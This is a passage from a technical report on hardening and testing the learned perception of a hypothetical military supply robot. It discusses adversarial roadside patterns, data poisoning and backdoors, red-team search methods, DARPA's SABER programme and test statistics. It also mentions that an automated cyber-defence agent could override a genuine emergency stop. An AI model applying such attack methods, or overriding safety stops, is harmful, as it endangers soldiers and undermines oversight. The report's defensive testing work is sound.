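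Choosing which version of the model to restore requires data provenance, a record of where each image came from, who labelled it and which models used it. Suppose an investigation finds that one ground station's labels have been wrong since March. The records would show that February's model is the latest one trained without those labels. Vehicles that go back to it would lose everything the model has learned since, perhaps including what the tracks look like in spring mud.

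The hypervisor on Nesti and colleagues' rover can shut down a compromised virtual computer and restore a trusted backup, but their experiments didn't test this feature.

### Encryption and erasure on capture

Madsen and colleagues note that a Moscow defence think tank announced a reward for anyone who delivered a THeMIS to Russian forces. The model on a captured vehicle stays secret only if the vehicle protects its encryption key.

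One option is to encrypt the model and load the key at departure into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. An enemy who removes the computer then can't read the model. But if a microwave pulse forces a restart, the vehicle can't read it either. A security chip with its own battery can keep the key through a restart and erase it if someone opens the case. Erasing a key is almost instant, whereas overwriting a 128-gigabyte drive takes minutes.

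A timer could also erase the key after a long stop. If it is set to 20 minutes, an enemy who jams and blocks the vehicle for that long can make the mission fail, even though the vehicle could have recovered from the delay. A setting longer than the 30 minutes of slack avoids this, but gives an enemy who reaches the vehicle early more time with a working computer.

### Different models across a fleet

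Running different models limits the damage from a single flaw if the models don't share it. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* also measured how well attacks carried over between models. The table shows the mean average precision of four detectors when the attack targeted the first one.

| Detector and backbone | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 (the target) | 30.2 | 0.18 |
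| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 |

Changing the detector but keeping the backbone gave almost no protection. The two detectors with different backbones still lost about half their scores, so they were only partly independent. The anomaly monitor worked best with pairs that had similar backbones, because an attack on one model disrupted both in different ways. An army therefore can't choose one pair that is best for both resisting attacks and detecting anomalies.

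The number of models also matters. In the earlier example of 100 vehicles sharing one model, the brigade had a 5 per cent chance of being left with fewer than the 80 it needed. With two models on 50 vehicles each, and an independent 5 per cent chance of a usable flaw in each model, that chance rises to 9.8 per cent, because a flaw in either model leaves only 50 vehicles working. But the chance of losing every vehicle falls from 5 to 0.25 per cent.

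With five models, each on 20 vehicles, the brigade falls short only if at least two of the models have flaws, which has a probability of 2.3 per cent. But if each model's monthly acceptance test takes 50 hours, five models need 250 hours of testing a month.

### Software that responds to intrusions

Signatures and encryption don't stop a part that arrives with malicious code in it. Madsen and colleagues trained software agents to respond to such attacks without an operator. In a simple simulation, an attacker kept switching components such as the brake, generator and high-voltage system, and the agents learned by trial and error to switch them back.

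The simulated mission needed 800 time steps of driving and had a limit of 1,800. With three components under attack, the two types of agent took 1,587 and 1,610 steps on average. With six, they took 1,742 and 1,760, so at least some missions probably ran out of time. The shortest of these averages is about twice the undisturbed time. A similar delay would stretch the supply vehicle's one-hour trip to about two hours, well beyond its 90-minute limit.

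The team then ran the agents on a real THeMIS over two days. The agents reversed the attacker's changes, though the vehicle jerked between accelerating and braking. The tests assumed that something else had already detected each attack, and the team didn't measure how well the vehicle met its mission objective. In simulation, the agents did better than random actions, but the study didn't compare them with a few fixed rules, such as releasing the brake if the planner never applied it.

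An agent that can release the brakes could also cancel a genuine emergency stop. On the supply vehicle, the agent should rank below the trusted controller. It should be able to restart the generator or isolate a faulty part, but not override a stop triggered by the lidar.

### The layers on the supply vehicle

The table gives measured costs where they exist. The other figures are estimates for the invented vehicle.

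| Layer | Use on the supply vehicle | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar cross-check | Shorter distance wins; lidar obstacles count without a camera match | Under 1 kg and about 8 W per lidar | Tall grass; false laser returns |
| Motion and map checks | Reject impossible distances and firm labels on marsh | Little computing; regular surveys | Moving objects; wrong position |
| Anomaly monitor | Slow down after five alarms in a row | 350 MB; about 0.25 s | Adaptive attacks; fog |
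| Trusted controller | Brake, then reverse to cover | Two processor cores and a 0.1 s cycle on the rover | Bogs; provoked stops |
| Speed limit | 6 km/h where sensors disagree | Five minutes per kilometre | Uses up slack |
| Operator | Decide unclear cases from a still image | About 30 s per question | Jamming; inattention |
| Signed, encrypted model | Check at start-up; key in a security chip | A fraction of a second | Stolen keys; earlier backdoors |
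| Cyber-defence agent | Restart or isolate faulty parts | Not yet measured on a mission | Needs reliable attack detection |

The distance check and the trusted controller both depend on lidar, so a single fragment through its cover could disable them. A second lidar at the other end of the hull would guard against this and let the vehicle reverse safely. A forward-facing radar would also help, because false laser pulses don't affect it. Both sensors would add cables that need filtering against electromagnetic pulses.

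## Testing a claim of protection

A supplier could fit the supply vehicle with a hardened detector, a lidar cross-check and a trusted controller and still not know how much protection they provide together. To find out, testers have to test the vehicle against people trying to defeat it. They also need a claim of protection precise enough that a test could disprove it.

### Writing a claim that can fail

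"Resistant to adversarial attack" is useless as a claim, because after any failure the supplier can reply that it meant a different attack. For the supply vehicle, a buyer might write this instead:

> Four engineers have the model file, the training images, 20 working days and $50,000. They may place flat printed objects up to 1 m wide along the route, at least 5 m from the vehicle's path. Their best attack must not make the vehicle fail its mission in more than 5 per cent of runs.

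The numbers are invented, but the buyer has to decide what the attackers know, what they can reach, how much time and money they have, and what counts as a failure.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of attacker access. On the supply vehicle, white-box attackers might hold the weights, grey-box attackers might know only the design and the public backbone, black-box attackers might be able to submit images and read the results, and hidden-box attackers might only be able to watch the vehicle drive past. Since the enemy will probably capture a vehicle sooner or later, the buyer should insist on the white-box result. A hidden-box test is still worth running, because the difference between the two results shows how much protection the army would lose with the first capture.

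The claim must also include a limit on false stops. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical attack detector whose developers earn a bonus only for catching attacks. Training then increases false alarms, perhaps until the device is unusable. An obstacle detector developed under the same incentive would make a vehicle stop for harmless objects such as bushes.

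### The model on its own

Testing starts with the model because running it on a bench costs almost nothing. The AI guidebook calls for measuring average and worst-case performance separately, since the two may need different methods.

To find average performance, testers measure it at chosen combinations of distance, light and weather and estimate what happens in between. This works for brakes, because if the supply vehicle stops in 0.7 m from 6 km/h and in 2.8 m from 12 km/h, its stopping distance from 9 km/h will lie between the two. But a detector that finds a rock at 10 m and at 12 m may still miss it at 11 m. According to the Department of Defense, standard statistical designs therefore tend to overestimate how predictable learned systems are. To find the worst case, testers need to search for it, using the result of each attempt to choose the next. Tools exist to automate this search,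 but they require the programme to already have a simulator approved as realistic enough.

Testers often lack correct labels for new images from the field. Metamorphic testing doesn't need them. Testers change an image in a way that shouldn't affect the model's answer, such as darkening it slightly, and count how often the answer changes. This reveals inconsistency, but a model that is consistently wrong will pass.

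Testers also need images that differ enough from the training images to show how the model handles unfamiliar ground, but not so much that it simply fails and the testers learn little. Researchers are still working out how to measure this difference. Developers can help by supplying a data card, a short record of where the training images came from, when and why they were collected, how the developers altered them and what they lack. If the card for the terrain classifier lists no images of snow, the testers can start with snowy terrain.

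None of this reliably finds a backdoor, but testers can measure how well the developer screens its data. They add 20 marked but harmless "poisoned" images to a copy of the training set, without telling the developer which ones, and count how many the screening catches. Catching 18 would be encouraging, at least for simple tampering.

### The model in the vehicle

The guidebook advises engineers to finish testing the model and make sure the rest of the system is stable before they join the two, because otherwise they can't tell which one caused a fault. They then move from pure simulation to real hardware with simulated surroundings, then to a prototype, and finally to a vehicle built to production standard. Each stage is more realistic and slower than the last, and developers who find a fault at the end may have to go back to collecting data.

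Minor hardware changes can disrupt a model that has passed every bench test. The guidebook's examples are a dirty camera lens and a new lightweight part. On the supply vehicle, testers should also repeat the detector's tests through the protective mesh and after a shock test.

The trusted controller needs tests of its own. The guidebook lists what testers have to verify, and on the supply vehicle the main points are:

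- The monitor recognises in time that the learned components have become unreliable, including on mud.
- Control passes to the fallback and back again without a jolt or a delay that matters.
- The fallback can do what the mission needs, not merely stop.
- The safeguards don't work against each other, as they would if the cyber-defence agent released a brake that the controller had applied.
- The computer has enough power and cooling to run everything at once on a hot day.

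### The mission against a red team

The Department of War's 2026 cyber test manual gives the most detailed US procedure for the last stage. It covers attacks through software and networks, but much of it applies equally well to attacks that use a roadside pattern.

A team independent of the developers first measures how the vehicle performs undisturbed. It may also search for signs that someone has already compromised the vehicle, which would distort this baseline. The team and the vehicle's owner agree on what the team may attack, and within those limits the team can change its approach as it learns. It has to test both the most likely attacks and the most dangerous ones, and assess what happens when an attacker exploits several weaknesses together. Where practical, ordinary operators and maintainers take part, so that the test also shows whether they notice the attack, contain it and restore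 the vehicle within the time the mission allows.

Suppose the red team places a printed pattern at a bend beside a marsh and jams the operator's link as the supply vehicle approaches. The testers record when the pattern comes into view, what the terrain classifier reports, whether the map check overrides that report and how long the vehicle is delayed. A vehicle that is delayed for four minutes and then carries on has passed. The testers don't count the run if the pattern blew over before the vehicle arrived.

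Some attacks are too dangerous to carry through, so the manual lets teams split them into separate events and combine the data. For example, testers could stop the supply vehicle at the edge of the marsh, then measure on another day how long a crew takes to pull it out. The combined result is less certain than a complete run, because a crew that expects the call will arrive sooner than one that doesn't.

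The manual lists 26 types of cyber test, including penetration testing and supply-chain testing. None is specific to learned components, so each programme has to design its own tests for them.

### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA started SABER to build an operational red team for AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) argued that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model, so nobody knew how well the attacks would work in real operations. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to prospective bidders, said that armed forces use AI-enabled systems "without knowing the risks" and that operational red teams for AI do not exist. Bastian manages the programme, so he has a reason to stress the gap, but no published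 field trial contradicts him.

Bastian's slides mark eight places where an attacker could interfere. The first is the surroundings, which an attacker can arrange so that the army collects poisoned images. Later ones include the sensors, data links, stored data and model file, and the last is the patch or trigger that the vehicle encounters in the field. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had focused too much on the model.

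SABER's red team can combine physical objects, machine-learning attacks, network intrusion and electronic warfare, but the programme covers only effects on the AI. Breaking into a camera to corrupt its images is within the programme, while merely jamming the radio until the operator loses contact is not. SABER would therefore leave out some threats to the supply vehicle.

The plan has two exercises of nine months each:

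| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission after electronic attack has removed human control |
| Owner's measure | Higher average speed | Higher success rate |
| Red team's measure | Lower average speed | Higher failure rate |
| Sensors | Camera, thermal, satellite navigation, lidar, radar, vegetation index | Camera, optionally thermal |

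Field experiments follow at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and each lasts at least seven days. According to DARPA, the red team has to consider effects on several sensors, which makes the ground exercise unusually relevant to the supply vehicle. A bidder's question described the ground vehicle as one from RACER, the agency's off-road driving programme, and DARPA didn't correct this in its answer. DARPA reports that RACER has since finished its eighth and last experiment at Fort Irwin in California.

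SABER's red team will share its findings with the vehicles' owners, but the programme does not cover repairs or aim to make anything more robust. The $3.9 million contract described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) pays for techniques to assess such systems by attacking them, although the article's title presents the work as defence.

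DARPA had planned to start the programme in November 2025. BAE received its award in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract on 4 May, with its field tests still to come. No results from either exercise appear to be public. The 24-month programme would end in late 2027 if it started on time, or in May 2028 if it started with Kitware's award. Much of the outcome may stay secret even then, because participants in the exercises need a clearance.

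### Working SABER's score

Bastian's slides measure the red team's effectiveness with one number:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B}$$

$B$ is the system's performance without an attack, and $N$ is its performance under attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, both converted to a common scale. The weights $\theta$ add up to one.

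Suppose a ground vehicle averages 12 km/h undisturbed and 7.2 km/h under attack, so that $P$ = 0.6. With $T$ = 0.5, $C$ = 0.3 and equal weights,

$$R = \frac{1}{(0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3} \approx 2.1$$

A stronger attack that cuts the speed to 3.6 km/h gives $P$ = 0.3 and raises $R$ to 2.7. A higher $R$ therefore means a more effective red team, as intended.

In the drone exercise the sign is reversed, because the slides use the mission success rate for $B$ and the mission *failure* rate for $N$. If the drone succeeds on 90 per cent of undisturbed missions and fails on 54 per cent under attack, $P$ is again 0.6. If a better attack makes it fail on 90 per cent, $P$ rises to 1 and $R$ drops to 1.7, even though the attack is better. The likely remedy is to use the success rate under attack for $N$, which also fits the slides' general definition. $R$ would then rise from 2.3 to 3.3.

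The slides also call $1/R$ a proxy for security risk. In the ground exercise, a vehicle that is quick, cheap and easy to attack has a high $R$ and so a low $1/R$, which would make the weakest vehicle look the safest. The slides date from March 2025, and DARPA may have corrected them since. Anyone who finds a SABER score in a report should still check how $P$ was calculated.

Even with the signs corrected, the single score $R$ hides too much. An attack that has no effect ($P$ = 1) but is quick and cheap ($T$ = $C$ = 0.1) scores 2.5, more than the attack that slowed the vehicle by 40 per cent. The slides show a boundary around the feasible combinations that might exclude such a case, but they give no values for the boundary. The programme also aims to raise $R$ by 40 per cent by the fourth experiment. Starting from 2.1, the red team could meet that target by cutting $T$ from 0.5 to 0.1, without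 slowing the vehicle any further. An assessor should therefore ask for $P$, $T$ and $C$ separately.

The supply vehicle must average 8 km/h to cover 12 km in 90 minutes. That is two thirds of its normal speed, so the mission fails if an attack pushes $P$ below 0.67. Speed is an incomplete measure, though, because a vehicle that drives quickly into an ambush scores well until it gets there.

### What 59 successes prove

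If a vehicle succeeds in each run with probability $p$, it succeeds in all of $n$ independent runs with probability $p^n$. For $p$ = 0.95 and $n$ = 59, this is about 0.048, so a vehicle with a true reliability of 95 per cent or less has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. Statisticians therefore say that 59 runs without a failure support 95 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence.

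| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

At ten minutes each, 59 runs take just under ten hours and 299 take about 50.

The result holds for one threat under one set of conditions, and only if the runs are independent. Fifty-nine trips past the same poster on the same sunny morning are closer to one independent run than to 59. Testing five kinds of attack by day, at dusk and at night would take 15 × 59 = 885 runs, or nearly 150 hours, so most programmes will do some of the testing in simulation.

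An opponent who adapts is a bigger problem than the number of conditions. Suppose one printed pattern in 100 defeats the obstacle detector every time and the other 99 never do. Testers who pick a new pattern at random for each of 59 runs have a 55 per cent chance of never picking one that works (0.99⁵⁹), so the vehicle is more likely to pass than fail. The vehicle is indeed 99 per cent reliable against random patterns, but an opponent with a copy of the detector can try 1,000 patterns on a computer and will almost certainly find one that defeats it.

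Testers can partly address this in two steps. The red team first searches freely until its budget runs out, then hands over its best attack. The testers then run that attack, unchanged, in at least 59 new runs. The runs have to be new because the red team chose the attack that looked best, and some of its apparent success may have been luck. A pass then supports the narrower but more useful claim that this team, with this knowledge and budget, found nothing that stops the vehicle more than one time in 20.

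A second red team working separately helps estimate how many flaws the first one missed. If one team finds six flaws and the other finds five, with three in common, a standard estimate of the total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The teams have found eight between them, so about two remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first.

### Repair and retest

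In the cyber manual's "test-fix-test" approach, the team checks that each repair works and hasn't opened a new weakness. Repeating the original attack isn't enough for learned components, because a detector retrained on one pattern may still fail against another. The red team therefore needs a few more days to try new attacks on the repaired model.

The manual also lists changes after which testers should reassess the risk. They include new software releases, replaced components, newly discovered weaknesses, new methods of attack, changes at a supplier and changes to the mission. For the supply vehicle, new weights belong at the top of the list. A workable scheme might have three levels:

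| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining | Unseen images; every earlier attack replayed on the bench; two days of new white-box search; 59 runs on the track against the best attack |
| New backbone, camera or lidar | The whole sequence, from the model to the mission |
| Urgent fix during operations | Bench tests only, with the vehicle limited to 6 km/h until the track runs are complete |

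Each test report should include the hash of the model file, so that nobody can present an old model's results as evidence for a new one. The AI guidebook points out that budgets easily miss the cost of continued testing after a system enters service. Armies usually shrink or disband test teams at that point, but a system that keeps learning or drifting needs its testers, tools and test sites for as long as soldiers use it.

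### Who is left to do the testing

The office of the US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which should check such tests, has become much smaller. It oversees the trials that the armed services run, and it issued the two survivability manuals of December 2024. DARPA also names it among the organisations meant to take over SABER's results.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any "non-statutory or redundant functions" and cut its civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), citing GAO, says authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented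 shortfalls", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

The Pentagon's fast-track programmes get the least attention. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E's oversight list covered only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. The Military Times version (2026) adds that the fast track falls outside the office's formal mandate, and that GAO asked lawmakers to consider adding it. A cheap autonomous vehicle bought that way could reach soldiers without any DOT&E review.

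The case for speed is serious. A six-month trial is useless for a drone that becomes obsolete within three months, and soldiers carry the ammunition themselves while the supply vehicle waits for approval. A small office that concentrates on its legal duties might also delay fewer programmes over paperwork.

Supporters of independent testing reply that people under pressure to deliver are poor judges of their own product. POGO, a US group that campaigns on government oversight, says in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that Congress created the office in 1983 after years of embarrassing failures, including deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle. Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do everything the law requires, according to CBS News. Both have ties or commitments that incline them to favour the office, but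 GAO's findings support the same view.

Speed and independence conflict less than this exchange implies. In an earlier report, GAO recommended involving testers when a programme plans its purchase, then testing in repeated short rounds. This approach suits learned components because a bench search takes days and each new model needs one anyway. But the approach requires testers who understand machine learning and have time for every programme, which would be hard to achieve with 30 posts.

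### An acceptance checklist for the supply vehicle

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments that tie each claim about a system to the evidence for it. The checklist below could serve as the outline of one. The figures apply only to the invented vehicle. "Completes the mission" means the vehicle delivers its load within 90 minutes, including any time lost to the attack.

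For each row, the buyer should note who ran the test and on which version of the vehicle and model. Where no test exists, the buyer should write "no evidence" rather than assume a pass. Gaps needn't rule out the vehicle. For example, an army could accept it for daytime trips on surveyed routes and hold back night missions until the thermal camera has its own test results.

| Claim | Test | Accept if |
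|---|---|---|
| Survives shell fragments | 20 mm fragment simulator at 520 m/s against exposed points of a loaded vehicle | It moves along its route again within 30 minutes, with the lidar and at least one camera working |
| Survives a nuclear pulse | Simulated pulse on the complete vehicle, then injected current with a margin at each connector | As above, and the detector's output on a recorded drive matches an undisturbed run |
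| Survives microwaves | Exposure at a field strength written into the contract, repeated after a typical workshop repair | As above |
| Works under jamming | Full missions without radio or satellite navigation, and others with a slowly shifting false position | It stays on its route and completes the mission |
| Recognises ground and obstacles | Images the developer has never seen, then a white-box search within the stated budget | Average and worst-case scores both meet the contract, and false stops fit within the 30 minutes of slack |
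| Resists objects along the route | The red team's best attack, unchanged, in 59 new runs for each agreed condition | No run fails |
| Stops safely when perception fails | Sudden solid obstacles on firm ground and on mud, with the learned components giving wrong answers | It never hits the obstacle, and it resumes without an operator |
| Has clean training data | Data card for every source; marked images hidden in a copy of the training set | The screening catches the agreed share |
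| Runs only approved models | Attempts to load an altered file and an outdated one | It refuses both and starts its signed fallback |
| Keeps its model secret after capture | A red team gets a stopped vehicle for an agreed number of days | The team recovers neither the model nor the key |
| Withstands combined attack | Full missions against an independent red team that can use jamming, intrusion and objects together | Mission losses stay below the agreed rate |
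| Stays protected after updates | Contract terms that give testers the weights, training data and settings; a written retest plan | Every model in service has a test report with a matching hash |
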